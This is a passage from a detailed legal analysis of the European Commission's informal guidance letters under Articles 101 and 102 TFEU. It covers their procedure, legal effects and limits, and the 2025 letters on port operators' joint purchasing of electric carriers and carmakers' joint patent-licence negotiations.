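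It is less clear whether this rule covers the informal talks. The Commission refers to information supplied "in the context of a request", which could include them, and confidentiality alone would not stop it from using what it learned later. A cautious company would describe its plan in general terms until it had decided to file.

The Commission has no deadline for answering a request. It promises its "best efforts" to tell the applicant "within a reasonable time" what it intends to do, but this promise does not cover the letter itself. Linklaters had asked for more certainty on timing and would have preferred a fixed date. The two letters of July 2025 are the only evidence of how long a full answer takes.

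If the Commission decides not to issue a letter, it must tell the applicant in writing. The Notice does not require it to give reasons or publish the refusal, and provides no appeal. Outsiders therefore cannot see which questions the Commission rejected as too familiar, too hypothetical or too unimportant. A list of refusals would help future applicants and show whether the small number of letters reflects low demand or a high rate of rejection.

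An applicant may withdraw its request at any time, and the Commission then issues no letter. A company that expects an unfavourable answer can therefore usually avoid having it published, although it cannot take back the information it has submitted. As a result, the published letters will tend to show cooperation that the Commission found acceptable, and a run of favourable letters does not mean that most requests succeed.

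### The letter itself

A guidance letter summarizes the facts and gives the main legal reasoning behind the Commission's view. This reasoning distinguishes it from the old comfort letters. The facts matter too, because another company can rely on the reasoning only as far as its own situation is similar.

The Commission can limit its letter to some of the questions in the request, or add points that the applicant did not raise. It can also set an expiry date, or make its view depend on certain conditions, such as a market share staying below a set level. An expiry date might suit cooperation in a fast-changing market, and would give the companies a clear time limit, which Monti found lacking in the Commission's emergency rules of 2020.

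The Commission publishes every letter on its website, after agreeing with the applicant on a version that protects business secrets. Competitors can therefore read the answer for free, while the first company to ask pays to prepare the request and exposes its plans. That company does get a response to its own facts and a qualified promise on fines. A trade association may be a better applicant than a single company because it can spread the cost over the members who will use the answer.

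### What changed from 2004 to 2022

Much of the 2004 text survives in the 2022 Notice. The changes to the conditions and the procedure are as follows:

| Subject | 2004 Notice | 2022 Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | No clarification in existing law, guidance or decisions | No sufficient clarity in EU law and no sufficient guidance at EU level |
| Interest in an answer | Clarification is useful | Public clarification adds value for legal certainty |
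| Economic importance | Importance from the consumer's point of view | Actual or potential importance, with particular regard to consumers |
| Priorities | Not a factor | Relevance to the Commission's priorities or the Union interest |
| Investment | Size relative to the companies, and whether the deal is structural, such as some joint ventures | Size of the investments made or planned |
| Further fact-finding | Rules out a letter | Allowed, including questions to third parties in exceptional cases |
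| Same question before the EU courts, or same agreement in other proceedings | No letter | Normally no letter |
| Applicant's own analysis | Reasons why the question is novel | Assessments of novelty, interest and the law itself |
| Contact before filing | Not mentioned | Informal and confidential |
| Time | No commitment | Best efforts to respond within a reasonable time |

The Commission still makes guidance subject to its enforcement priorities, refuses to consider hypothetical questions, and can reuse what applicants tell it. Cuatrecasas, in *New commission notice on informal guidance concerning articles 101 and 102 TFEU* (2022), also found the rules on the content of letters essentially unchanged.

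Commentators disagree about how much difference this makes. Noerr thinks the word "sufficient" may lower the degree of uncertainty a company has to show, and concludes that the criteria are somewhat more relaxed. Mayer Brown sees a valuable new opportunity for companies in fast-changing sectors. But Ünekbas calls most of the changes cosmetic, and Slaughter and May notes that several features that may have deterred companies remain, and that the information requirements have become heavier.

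Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different parts of the procedure. Noerr and Mayer Brown emphasise the test for which questions the Commission may answer, which is now easier to meet. Under the old wording, the Commission could have rejected a question because one general remark in a judgment offered some clarification. It can now ask whether that remark tells the company what to do. Ünekbas's failure to discuss this change weakens his claim that little of substance is new. Allowing further fact-finding also helps, since a new question rarely comes with every relevant fact.

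Slaughter and May focuses on the drawbacks of asking for guidance. The applicant has to write more than before and still risks giving the Commission material for an investigation. Linklaters is between the two groups. It welcomes most of the changes but expects that companies may still hesitate to ask, even where the Commission would have a real interest in answering.

The two letters of July 2025 are weak evidence that the threshold is lower. The Commission had announced that it wanted to use the procedure more, and its discretion is so wide that it might have issued the same letters under the old text simply because it was more willing to.

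### How new guidelines close questions

Whether a question is novel depends on what the Commission and the courts have already published, so a question can become ineligible while a company is still preparing its request. A judgment or an earlier guidance letter can make it ineligible, and general guidelines usually rule out more questions at once.

The largest recent example is the Commission's first guidelines on exclusionary abuses under Article 102, adopted on 3 September 2026. An exclusionary abuse is conduct by which a dominant company shuts out its rivals. Work on the guidelines began in March 2023 and a draft followed in August 2024, according to the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026). Before the guidelines, companies had only a 2009 paper on the Commission's enforcement priorities, which the Commission amended in 2023 and has now withdrawn. White & Case's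 *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 10 October 2026.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) mostly summarise the case law, but they also state the Commission's position on issues that the courts have not dealt with or that are open to interpretation. Those issues are the most likely to pass the novelty test, but once the Commission has explained its view of one, a company will find it hard to argue that there is no sufficient guidance at EU level.

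Consider a dominant company whose conduct makes it harder for rivals to sell their products but also reduces pollution. Before September 2026 it could have asked whether benefits to the wider public can justify conduct that would otherwise be an abuse. The guidelines now give a method, which the Commission borrowed from its Horizontal Guidelines for agreements between competitors. The company must:

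1. describe the benefits clearly, and show that they have occurred or are likely to occur;
2. define who receives them;
3. show that the consumers harmed by its conduct substantially overlap with those beneficiaries;
4. show that the share of the benefits reaching those consumers at least makes up for the harm they suffer, if necessary together with other benefits they receive.

The company may still find it hard to measure the benefits or prove the overlap, but these are now mainly problems of evidence, which a guidance letter is not meant to resolve. The company would need to find a narrower legal question that the method leaves open.

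Under the guidelines, the Commission normally rejects a common defence of dominant companies in technology markets, that higher profits let them spend more on research and so eventually benefit consumers. It considers the link too indirect. A company that wanted a letter on this point would have to explain how its case differs legally, not just why its research is unusually valuable.

Other parts are less definite. The Commission considers dominance generally unlikely below a 40% market share but allows exceptions, for example where customers depend on the company or its rivals lack capacity. It also accepts that high shares may be weak evidence of dominance in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, because they may not last. A company with a 45% share of such a market therefore cannot be sure whether it is dominant. But its uncertainty is mostly about the facts of the market,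 so it would probably not qualify for a letter.

Criticism of the guidelines could help an applicant argue that a question is still open. Alden Abbott, in *Competing Too Well* (2026), complains that they leave the Commission considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful. If he is right, some points may still lack sufficient clarity. The law firm Freshfields argues that the guidelines are not a neutral summary of the case law, because they concentrate on the parts that make enforcement easier. That criticism is less useful to an applicant, since a one-sided guideline can still be clear. The Commission would also be judging the clarity of its own recent work, so it is unlikely to find the guidelines unclear very often.

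The guidelines do not deal specifically with exploitative abuses under Article 102, such as excessive prices or unfair terms, although their general sections on dominance and justification are relevant to these abuses. The Commission also admits that it cannot give specific guidance for every scenario.

The effect is smaller for competitors that want to cooperate, because the guidelines do not change the rules on Article 101. However, Article 102 can also apply to a group of companies if contracts or other links between them give them a joint dominant position. Most questions about cooperation fall under the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, and an applicant would have to show that those guidelines do not give enough clarity on its question.

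## What protection a guidance letter gives

In a guidance letter, the European Commission conditionally promises not to fine the applicant. The agreement can still turn out to be unlawful, and national authorities, courts and customers can still act against it. The Commission sets out the legal effects in points 23 to 27 of the 2022 Notice.

### What the Commission commits itself to

Under point 23, the applicant remains responsible for its self-assessment, even after a favourable letter. The letter contains the Commission's observations on the facts it received and creates no rights or obligations for the applicant or anyone else. A rival that objects to a letter probably cannot ask for its annulment by the EU courts, which review only acts with binding legal effects. An applicant that receives an unfavourable letter may still go ahead with its plan, although it would then find it hard to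 claim that it was unaware of the problem.

Under point 24, a guidance letter cannot prejudge how the EU courts will answer the same question. If they later read Article 101 differently, their reading prevails. This could happen soon after a letter is issued, because any national court in the EU can refer a question to the Court of Justice, and the questions they refer tend to be unresolved ones.

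Point 25 allows the Commission to investigate the same agreement again. It will take its letter into account, but subject to changes in the facts, new aspects that it discovers or a complainant raises, new case law, market developments, and "wider changes of the Commission's policy". The Commission could therefore change its mind because its policy had changed, even if the agreement and the market had stayed the same. Ünekbas reads the case law as allowing this too.

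In point 25, the Commission also promises that it will not, "in principle", fine applicants for anything they do in good-faith reliance on the letter. Ünekbas counts this among the few additions to the old text. The words "in principle" allow for exceptions, which the Commission does not describe.

The promise covers only applicants. A company that copies the agreement can use the Commission's reasoning but cannot claim the immunity. The Notice leaves unclear whether a trade association's members count as applicants when the association applies, so members that want protection would be wise to add their own names to the request.

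The Commission can modify or revoke a letter if the public interest requires it. A footnote adds that it can examine the agreement and impose fines without doing so first. A letter still on the Commission's website is therefore not proof that the company is still safe. But the promise should prevent a fine if the company acted in good faith, so the footnote probably matters most where the company has lost that protection for some other reason. The Notice does not deal with conduct before a revocation, but the natural reading is that such conduct stays protected, since the promise covers action taken in reliance on the letter.

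Under point 26, a guidance letter becomes inoperative if the applicant's information differs materially from the truth, even if the applicant did not intend to mislead anyone. An applicant also cannot claim good faith if the facts behind the letter have materially changed since it was issued. Suppose several AI developers get a letter for a scheme to share reports of attacks on their systems, on the basis that an independent body removes all information about future products. If they later start telling each other their release dates, they can no longer rely on the letter.

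Changes in the market are harder to judge because the Notice does not define a material change. In *Langnese-Iglo* (1995), a case about exclusive supply agreements for ice cream in Germany, the Commission sent a comfort letter, then reopened the matter after new competitors entered the market. Ünekbas reads the case as confirming that even a slight shift in market shares can justify withdrawing a letter. A successful agreement tends to increase the parties' market shares, so they could lose their immunity because the agreement worked, which he calls an "efficiency offence in disguise".

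Ünekbas probably overstates this risk, though it is real. In *Langnese-Iglo*, the court considered whether the Commission could reopen its file, not whether it could fine a company that had relied on a letter. The 2022 Notice separates the two issues. A market development is enough for the Commission to look at the agreement again, but a company loses its good faith only if the facts on which the letter is based have materially changed. An applicant can reduce the uncertainty by asking the Commission to state in the letter which market shares it would still accept.

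### How much the promise on fines is worth

A guidance letter has no legal force, but it can protect a company from fines because the Commission's promise is in the Notice, and the Commission's general notices limit what the Commission itself may do. In *Expedia* (2012), the French competition authority had fined the travel company Expedia €500,000 over a partnership with the state railway SNCF to sell travel online. Expedia argued that the partnership was too small to matter under a Commission notice on minor agreements. The Court of Justice held that the notice did not bind the French authority, but that the Commission could not depart from its own notice without breaching general principles of EU law, such as equal treatment and the protection of legitimate expectations. A company that the Commission fined despite good-faith reliance on a guidance letter would therefore have a decent argument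 in the EU courts.

A company that had relied only on its lawyers would have a much weaker argument. In *Schenker* (2013), about thirty Austrian freight forwarders had agreed on prices for domestic transport. An Austrian court had accepted their arrangement as a minor cartel under national law, and a law firm had advised them that it was lawful. The Court of Justice held that neither the legal advice nor the national decision protected them from a fine for infringing EU law. A company can invoke legitimate expectations only if the competent authority has given it precise assurances, and a private lawyer cannot give assurances on the authority's behalf. Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court on the case, had proposed a narrow exception for companies that relied in good faith on specialist outside counsel, but the Court did not adopt it.

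A guidance letter therefore protects a company against Commission fines better than any legal opinion it can buy. The improvement may be small in practice, because companies facing genuine legal uncertainty already faced little risk of fines. For applicants, the 2022 Notice brings the Commission's usual leniency closer to a commitment.

Even if companies avoid a fine because of their letter, the Commission can still find an infringement and order them to end their agreement. Ünekbas points out that ending it can be expensive if they have built a costly venture or a complex set of contracts around it. National courts cannot contradict the Commission's finding, so customers who sue for damages would not have to prove the infringement.

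### Who else can act against the company

Under point 27, national authorities and courts may take account of a letter "as they see fit". A national competition authority can still open its own case, prohibit the agreement and impose a fine, and the Commission's promise does not cover that fine. Under *Expedia*, a general notice addressed to companies across the EU does not bind national authorities, so a letter to one applicant almost certainly does not bind them either.

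The company could rely on the reasoning in *Schenker* to argue that the Commission had given it precise assurances. This argument is better than the freight forwarders', because the Commission, unlike a national authority, has the power to declare that Article 101 does not apply. But the Commission has stated in the Notice that its letters create no rights and do not bind national authorities, so it is difficult to read a letter as an assurance about what those authorities will do.

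Open conflict between the Commission and a national authority is unlikely, though, partly because the Commission may consult the national authorities before it answers. Under Article 11 of Regulation 1/2003, a national authority must also inform the Commission at least 30 days before it prohibits an agreement under EU law, and the Commission can take over the case by opening its own proceedings. It has no duty to do this for a company with a letter, but it would have an obvious reason to if the authority was about to reject the letter's reasoning.

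The Commission cannot take a case away from a national court. The leading judgment on the weight of informal letters in court is *Guerlain* (1980). French prosecutors had brought criminal charges because several perfume companies refused to supply certain retailers. The companies relied on comfort letters about their distribution agreements. The Court of Justice held that such letters do not bind national courts, which can reach a different conclusion on the information before them, but that the courts may take the Commission's opinion into account.

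A guidance letter should carry more weight than those comfort letters because it contains legal reasoning that a judge can follow and test. But the judge will hear from both sides, whereas the Commission normally works from the applicant's description. If the claimant produces evidence that the Commission never saw, the letter may carry little weight.

In *Guerlain*, the Court also allowed France to apply stricter national competition rules despite the letters. For agreements, this part of the judgment has lost most of its importance, because under Regulation 1/2003 national competition law may not prohibit an agreement that complies with Article 101. But member states may have stricter laws on what a company does on its own, so a company with a favourable letter on Article 102 could still be breaking national law.

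Private lawsuits may be the most serious remaining risk. Because a prohibited agreement is void, a partner that regrets the deal can argue in court that it is not bound. Customers or suppliers can claim compensation without waiting for an authority to find an infringement. Where national law makes damages depend on fault, a letter might help a defendant show that it was not negligent, but it would not defeat the claim that the agreement was unlawful.

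Two judgments from 2025, which the European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) summarises, make such claims easier to bring:

- In *ASG 2*, a group of sawmills had transferred their claims to a single company, which sued on their behalf without a prior infringement decision. The Court of Justice held that national law may not prevent this if claimants have no equivalent way to combine their claims and individual actions would be impossible or excessively difficult. Many small losses can therefore add up to one large lawsuit.
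- *Nissan Iberia* concerned claims that follow an infringement decision by a national authority. The time limit for suing cannot start to run until nobody can appeal against that decision any more, which may be years after the companies ended their agreement.

A letter has no legal effect outside the EU, including in Britain, where the authority applies British law. In the United States, federal agencies, state attorneys general and private claimants can all bring antitrust cases, and successful private claimants can recover three times their loss. This is a significant gap for American AI developers, because any cooperation between them would also need to comply with American law. Potential claimants could find an official description of what the companies were doing in the published letter.

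### The stronger instrument in Article 10

A company that wanted certainty would prefer a formal finding under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 that Article 101 or 102 does not apply. An agreement can qualify either because it does not restrict competition or because it meets the four conditions of Article 101(3). According to recital 14 of the regulation, the legislature intended Article 10 particularly for new types of agreement, so it covers many of the same cases as guidance letters.

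| | Guidance letter | Article 10 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the procedure | One or more companies, by request | The Commission, on its own initiative |
| Main condition | A novel question, and an interest in a public answer | The public interest of the Union |
| Views of others | The Commission may consult national authorities and, in exceptional cases, third parties | The Commission must consult a committee of national authorities and give interested third parties at least a month to comment |
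| National authorities and courts | Free to disagree | May not contradict the decision |
| Challenge in the EU courts | Probably impossible | Possible |
| Use | First two letters in 2025 | No known decision |

The binding effect comes from Article 16 of the regulation, which prevents national authorities and courts from taking decisions that run counter to a Commission decision on the same agreement. A court that thought the Commission was wrong would have to ask the Court of Justice whether the decision was valid. Claimants would therefore find it very hard to win damages for conduct covered by an Article 10 decision, at least while the facts remained the same. Enforcers outside the EU could still act against that conduct.

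Ünekbas mentions Cortese, who expected that Article 10 decisions might make up for the lack of informal guidance after 2004. But the Commission does not seem to have ever adopted one.

The Commission has reason to be cautious about Article 10 decisions. Such a decision would commit authorities and courts in all 27 member states to one answer on a question nobody has much experience with. It would also look much like the old individual exemptions. With a guidance letter, the Commission can give an opinion and correct it later if the market develops differently, but this leaves the company with most of the legal risk. Companies cannot apply for an Article 10 decision. They can only suggest one and try to persuade the Commission that the Union as a whole needs it.

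### Whether the current reform would change this

The revision of Regulation 1/2003 will probably leave both instruments much as they are. The European Commission's *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025), the call for evidence that opened the consultation, lists options for faster investigations and better coordination with national authorities, but none concerns Article 10 or guidance letters. The Commission said it would explore whether to adapt "related Notices", which could include the 2022 Notice, but it proposed no specific change.

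Companies do not seem to have pressed the issue either. In November 2025, the European Commission gave member states a list of the other topics respondents had raised. The list included legal privilege, remedies, deadlines, transparency and fines, but not guidance letters.

Some of the options could still affect a company that holds a letter. One would abolish formal complainants' right to a decision when the Commission rejects their complaint. At present, a rival can indirectly contest the reasoning in a guidance letter by complaining about the agreement and challenging the rejection in the EU courts. Without a rejection decision, it would probably have to sue in a national court instead. Another option would no longer allow stricter national laws on unilateral conduct. That would make letters on Article 102 more useful, but the national authorities want to keep the present system. The Commission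 is also considering faster interim measures, which it could use to stop an agreement while it investigates, whether or not the companies have a letter.

In May 2026, the European Commission still described the revision as ongoing. It had told member states that it would consult the European Parliament until mid-2027 and expected the Council to adopt the new regulation in 2027 or 2028. A company that asks for guidance in early 2027 will therefore almost certainly do so under the existing regulation.

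## The two guidance letters of July 2025

The Commission issued its first two guidance letters on 9 July 2025. One went to APM Terminals, a port operator that wanted to buy electric vehicles together with other operators. The other went to BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Thyssenkrupp and Volkswagen, which wanted to negotiate patent licences as a group. The applicants had filed both requests in December 2024, so each answer took about seven months. The Commission published the texts on 3 September 2025, according to MLex's *Car industry sees full EU antitrust guidance on patent-licensing group* (2025) and *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan* (2025).

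The Commission issued both letters under the 2022 Notice, so it had to find a novel or unresolved legal question in each request. Many lawyers and journalists nonetheless call them "comfort letters", like the pandemic letters. Both answers were favourable, with conditions. In both cases the cooperating companies were buyers, so the natural starting point was the Commission's existing guidance on joint purchasing.

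### When competitors buy together

Companies that combine their orders can often get a better price, and some of the saving may reach their customers. The Commission therefore accepts much joint purchasing in its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, but it also describes several ways the practice can harm competition.

A group that buys a large part of what suppliers sell can push prices so low that suppliers invest less in better products. The group may also make it harder for rival buyers to get supplies. If its members compete with each other as sellers, joint purchasing can help them coordinate their own prices, and this risk grows with the share of costs they have in common. Two bakeries that jointly buy flour, energy and packaging may have almost identical costs, so each can guess the other's prices fairly well. They would learn very little about each other if they jointly bought only paper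 bags.

As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers buyers unlikely to have market power if together they make no more than 15% of the purchases in the market where they buy and no more than 15% of the sales in the market where they sell. A group above either limit can still be lawful, but someone has to examine its likely effects in detail.

None of this helps a buyer cartel, which is a restriction by object. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 101* (2026), which cover technology licensing, the main test for a buyer cartel is whether the buyers deal with the supplier individually or collectively. Suppose four companies need the same component. If they agree that none will pay more than €10 and then negotiate separately, they have formed a buyer cartel. If they appoint one negotiator, who tells the supplier whom it represents, the Commission will normally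 look at the arrangement's effects instead. Openness is not a complete defence, though. The Commission notes in a footnote that it has punished buyer cartels that began fairly openly, and cites its 2003 decision on French beef.

### Electric carriers for European ports

The request from APM Terminals, part of the Maersk shipping group, concerned straddle and shuttle carriers, the tall vehicles that lift containers and carry them around a terminal. Most in European ports run on diesel. CDE Almería's *Commission issues guidance on sustainability deal to cut CO₂ emissions*, which reproduces the Commission's announcement, gives two main reasons why operators have been reluctant to buy battery-electric ones.

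Electric carriers cost significantly more, and one supplier's chargers may not work with another supplier's carriers. An operator that installs one supplier's chargers may therefore have to keep buying that supplier's carriers, which is an unattractive commitment while the technology is still developing.

The operators wanted to tackle both problems together. They would pool part of their future demand, so that suppliers could expect larger and more predictable orders, and agree on minimum technical specifications, so that equipment from different suppliers would work together. Suppose a manufacturer spends €20 million on a production line. It has to recover €400,000 per vehicle if it sells 50, but only €100,000 if it sells 200. Several terminal operators might be able to promise 200 orders together even if none could do so alone.

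An operator that switched alone would also bear costs that its rivals avoided. The law firm De Brauw (2025) calls this the "first mover disadvantage" and gives it as a reason competitors may want to adopt greener practices together.

The Commission concluded that the agreement raised no concerns under Article 101, provided that it contained certain safeguards. The announcement describes three of them:

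- Each operator must remain able to buy carriers independently.
- The operators must cap the volume of demand they pool, so that the agreement does not have anti-competitive effects on suppliers.
- They may exchange competitively sensitive information only as far as the agreement strictly requires.

Members of the group remain free to buy alone, which keeps some competition between them. A supplier that dislikes the group's terms can approach a member directly, and a member that wants a different vehicle can order it. The specifications set only a minimum, which should leave suppliers room to compete by offering something better.

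The cap is more unusual. As Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment* points out, the Commission did not limit market share in this case, although it did for the carmakers. This is probably because hardly anyone except container terminals needs straddle carriers, so a few large operators could easily account for more than 15% of purchases. A 15% limit might have made the project too small to be useful.

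A cap on volume also addresses this risk. Suppose the participating operators buy 40% of all carriers in Europe but pool only a quarter of their needs. They then negotiate jointly over 10% of total demand, and suppliers can compete for each operator's remaining orders separately. In its announcement, the Commission gives the cap's purpose but no figure.

The limit on information matters because the operators also compete for shipping lines' business. An operator's orders for new carriers indicate fairly well how much capacity it plans to add, and when. Its rivals do not need this information to negotiate a price for the vehicles, at least if someone independent adds up the orders.

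The expected fall in CO₂ emissions probably mattered more to the Commission's decision to answer the request than to the agreement's legality. If the cap prevents harm to suppliers and the other safeguards preserve competition between the operators, there may be no restriction of competition for a climate benefit to outweigh. The Commission's conclusion seems to follow this reasoning, so the letter is weak evidence of how the Commission would treat an agreement that clearly restricts competition but also brings large public benefits.

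The guidance applies for five years, until July 2030, and only in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Five years should be enough time to order and receive the vehicles. By then, electric carriers may be common enough that operators no longer need to pool their demand.

The Commission relied primarily on information from APM Terminals, although suppliers would presumably have had views on a plan to make them lower their prices. The Commission names only APM Terminals as the applicant, while A&L Goodbody's *A turning point for sustainability cooperation under competition law* describes the plan as an initiative of APM Terminals and several other operators. The Commission's promise on fines would probably not cover an operator that joined the project but did not apply.

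### Why the carmakers wanted to negotiate together

A modern car has a mobile connection that must comply with a technical standard such as 4G or 5G. Each standard uses thousands of patented inventions. A patent is called standard-essential if a manufacturer cannot make a product that complies with the standard without using it. Since the manufacturer has no alternative, standards bodies and competition law usually require the patent's owner to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

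Owners and manufacturers often disagree about a fair price, and some disputes have lasted for years. *BMW, Mercedes, Thyssenkrupp and VW can negotiate jointly* (2024), a press release from the Bundeskartellamt, the German competition authority, puts the worldwide market for mobile licences in the tens of billions of euros.

Patent owners have long been able to act together through patent pools, which sell a single licence covering many owners' patents. According to Bristows' *Some comfort at last*, the Commission encourages these pools as an efficient solution. The four German companies wanted a similar arrangement for buyers, which they called the Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group. Three make cars, and the fourth, Thyssenkrupp, is an industrial group that supplies parts. Bird & Bird's *Joint purchasing or buyer cartel* explains that they planned to negotiate mainly over patents for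 4G, 5G and the future 6G standard, used for in-car connectivity and automated driving.

The companies' official argument was that negotiating jointly would cost less. Four companies that each deal with 30 patent owners need 120 sets of negotiations, while a joint negotiator needs only 30. The companies can also share their expertise on which patents are valid, which are really essential and what they are worth. A large patent owner often knows more about these questions than any single manufacturer.

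The saving is much smaller if the owners already license their patents through a pool, because the group then only reduces four negotiations to one. This weakens the case for the group in the car industry. ip fray's *EU Commission issues comfort letter to Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group* (2025) reports that most of the industry already has licences from Avanci, a platform that licenses many owners' mobile patents together. According to ip fray, this is why carmakers face hardly any litigation over these patents, and why patent owners and pool managers doubt that the group is needed.

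The companies presumably also hoped to pay less. This is a normal reason for joint purchasing, but it is what the patent owners feared.

### The German clearance and the Commission's conditions

The four companies first went to the Bundeskartellamt, which announced on 10 June 2024 that it would "tolerate" the group. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said the decision followed extensive investigations. He noted that competition law already allowed patent owners to bundle their licences, and that this was the authority's first examination of cooperation among licensees.

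The German authority attached several conditions. The group had to work only on standards that were not specific to the automotive sector. Patent owners had to be free to refuse joint negotiations, in practice as well as in law. Suppliers to the car industry had to be able to take part. Members had to keep their exchange of information to an absolute minimum, and to notify the authority before extending the group's work to technologies more specific to cars or making other significant changes to its organisation or activities.

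Six months later the companies put their question to the Commission. A German clearance could not reassure them about the rest of the EU, and patent licences usually cover many countries. The Commission reached much the same result, on four main conditions:

1. The group negotiates only over standards that are not specific to the automotive sector.
2. Its members account for no more than 15% of total demand for the relevant licences.
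3. Joint negotiation is voluntary, so a patent owner can choose to deal with the companies individually.
4. The members exchange only the information they need for the joint negotiations.

The restriction to general standards is closely connected with the 15% limit. Phones, tablets, smart meters and many other devices use 4G, so the car industry makes up a small part of the demand for 4G licences. The Bundeskartellamt found that the share would stay below 15% even if other automotive companies joined later. A standard that only cars use would be different, because carmakers and their suppliers would be almost the only customers.

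The group did not fit the rule of thumb on the selling side. BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen compete with each other, and the Bundeskartellamt found that the companies' combined share exceeded 15% in at least some automotive markets. It accepted the group anyway, because licences for standard-essential patents usually account for less than 1% of a vehicle's production cost. The Commission relied on an even smaller figure. *Buying into Buyer Cartels*, a critical Wolters Kluwer essay that cites the letter, reports that 4G licences cost less than 0.1% of the price of the members' best-selling cars.

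On a €40,000 car, 0.1% is €40. Even if all four companies paid the same royalty, they would learn almost nothing about each other's total costs and would find it no easier to align the prices of their cars, as with the paper bags in the bakery example. The 15% figure is therefore a first check, and a group that exceeds it in one market may still pass if the companies can show why the usual harm is unlikely.

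Bird & Bird's commentary on the German decision warned that it was probably not the best precedent for other licensing groups, which seems right. The decision rested mainly on two facts: phone makers and others buy most of the licences, and the licences are a tiny part of the cost of a car. A group of phone makers could not rely on either.

### The patent owners' objections

Opponents of the group told the Commission that carmakers would use it to force royalties below FRAND levels and to engage in collective "hold-out", in which they keep using the technology while refusing to agree on a price. Bristows reports that the Commission did not accept these objections. They deserve a closer look because patents differ from most things that companies buy jointly.

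*Buying into Buyer Cartels* concludes that a licensing group looks more like a buyer cartel than like ordinary joint purchasing. A company that wants steel has to pay for it before it can build anything, but a carmaker can build a 4G connection into its cars and negotiate the licence afterwards, because the standard is public. The essay points out that the buyer therefore already has the product when negotiations begin and loses little by delaying. Not much is left to negotiate except the price.

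It adds that buyer cartels are more stable than seller cartels. A member of a seller cartel can gain by secretly undercutting the others and taking their customers, but a member of a buyer cartel gains nothing by secretly paying more, unless the goods are scarce and paying extra might secure them. Patents do not run out, so members of a licensing group would have little reason to leave and sign separate licences while a cheaper joint one was still possible.

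The condition that joint negotiation must be voluntary only partly addresses this problem. A patent owner can refuse to talk to the group and invite BMW to negotiate alone, but BMW can reply slowly. If all four companies reply slowly, each for its own reasons, it may be impossible to prove that they coordinated.

Patent law gives the owner better protection. The owner can sue for infringement and ask the court for an injunction to stop sales of the cars, and that threat gives each company a reason to settle. A manufacturer can defend itself under Article 102 by arguing that an owner who promised FRAND terms is abusing a dominant position. But the Commission warns in its 2026 guidelines that group members that delay negotiations may lose this defence. That risk may still be small compared with the royalties at stake.

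The essay also disputes how the Commission measures the 15%. In its notice on market definition, the Commission accepts that one type of customer can form a separate market if suppliers can identify those customers, customers of different types cannot easily resell to each other, and the price difference persists. The essay argues that carmakers meet these conditions. Everyone knows which companies make cars, a phone maker cannot pass its licence on to one, and royalties depend on the product. Cars also need some features more than other devices do. A fast network response can be critical for a vehicle but hardly matters for a smart meter.

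The four companies could be well below the threshold under one of these market definitions and far above it under the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that makers of all devices pay €10 billion a year for mobile patents, carmakers pay €500 million of it, and the group's members pay half of the carmakers' share. The group would then have 2.5% of a market for all mobile licences but 50% of a market for car licences.

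In the 2026 guidelines, the Commission explains that the deciding factor is which alternatives the patent owner has. That approach does not obviously favour the carmakers. If carmakers offer a steel producer too little, it can sell the same steel to a builder. A patent owner cannot replace lost royalties like this, because it can license phone makers whether or not the carmakers take a licence. However, an owner that earns 5% of its income from cars can refuse a poor offer and go to court without endangering its business. The group's share of demand is therefore still a sensible indication of how much pressure it can apply, but it is less reliable for patents than for ordinary goods, especially where an owner's patents are valuable mainly in cars.

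The Commission treated the low cost of the licences as a reason not to worry about car prices. The essay raises the question of why carmakers need more bargaining power to reduce such a small cost. One possible answer is that small amounts add up, since a saving of €10 per car is worth €20 million a year to a company that sells two million cars. But patent owners would lose the same €20 million, and some of them are European companies that spend part of their royalties on research.

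On the whole, the Commission's conclusion is defensible for a group with a small share of demand, but the critics are right that its safety depends heavily on one disputed calculation. The Commission's condition at least puts most of the risk on the companies, which cannot rely on the letter if they misjudge their market share.

### The American investigation

American officials took the objections more seriously. In October 2025 Dina Kallay, a senior official in the US Department of Justice's antitrust division, called the Commission's letter "concerning and unusual", according to ip fray's *U.S. deputy antitrust chief* (2026). MLex (2026) reported that the department sent all four companies formal demands for information in late December and early 2026. Its officials were concerned that the joint negotiations might be collusion under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American counterpart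 of Article 101. BMW said it had received a voluntary request and had responded to it.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) described the group's ultimate aim as becoming the sole European buyer. That is an exaggeration if the relevant market includes phones, since the Commission's conditions limit the group to 15% of demand. It is more plausible if licences for cars are a separate market, so the transatlantic dispute depends partly on the same question of market definition.

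Linsey McCallum, a Commission competition official, defended the letter at a conference. "We know a buyers' cartel when we see it," McCallum said, according to MLex's *German carmakers' cooperation on licensing backed by EU antitrust official*, and cited the Commission's record of fines as evidence that it did not do favours for European companies. *Buying into Buyer Cartels*, which criticises the letter, uses the same record as a reason to distrust the companies. It mentions that the Commission fined car manufacturers and their association €458 million in April 2025 over a cartel on the recycling of old vehicles, three months before it issued the letter. Neither argument settles whether this group would be harmful.

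By late March 2026 the two authorities were discussing the matter with each other, according to Vasant (2026). The practical difficulty for the companies is that patent owners and manufacturers often agree on a single worldwide licence. Sisvel's *DoJ probes auto LNG* points out that the group may be unable to negotiate such licences at all if American law forbids it. The point is sound, although Sisvel has an interest in the outcome because it manages patent pools.

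BMW told MLex in March 2026 that the group "has never been implemented". The companies had not negotiated any licences through it, more than eight months after the Commission's favourable letter and nearly two years after the German authority's. BMW gave no reason. The American investigation is an obvious deterrent, but it cannot explain the whole delay because it began only in December 2025.

### What was new about each question

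The car question had a clear claim to be new. Mundt had said that the German authority was breaking new ground, and the German answer did not count against the request because only EU-level sources matter for the novelty test. The Commission had published guidance on patent pools, in which sellers cooperate, and on joint purchasing in general. It had not explained whether companies that negotiate jointly over patents they may already be using are purchasing jointly or doing something closer to forming a buyer cartel. This question of legal classification would arise in any industry that uses standards.

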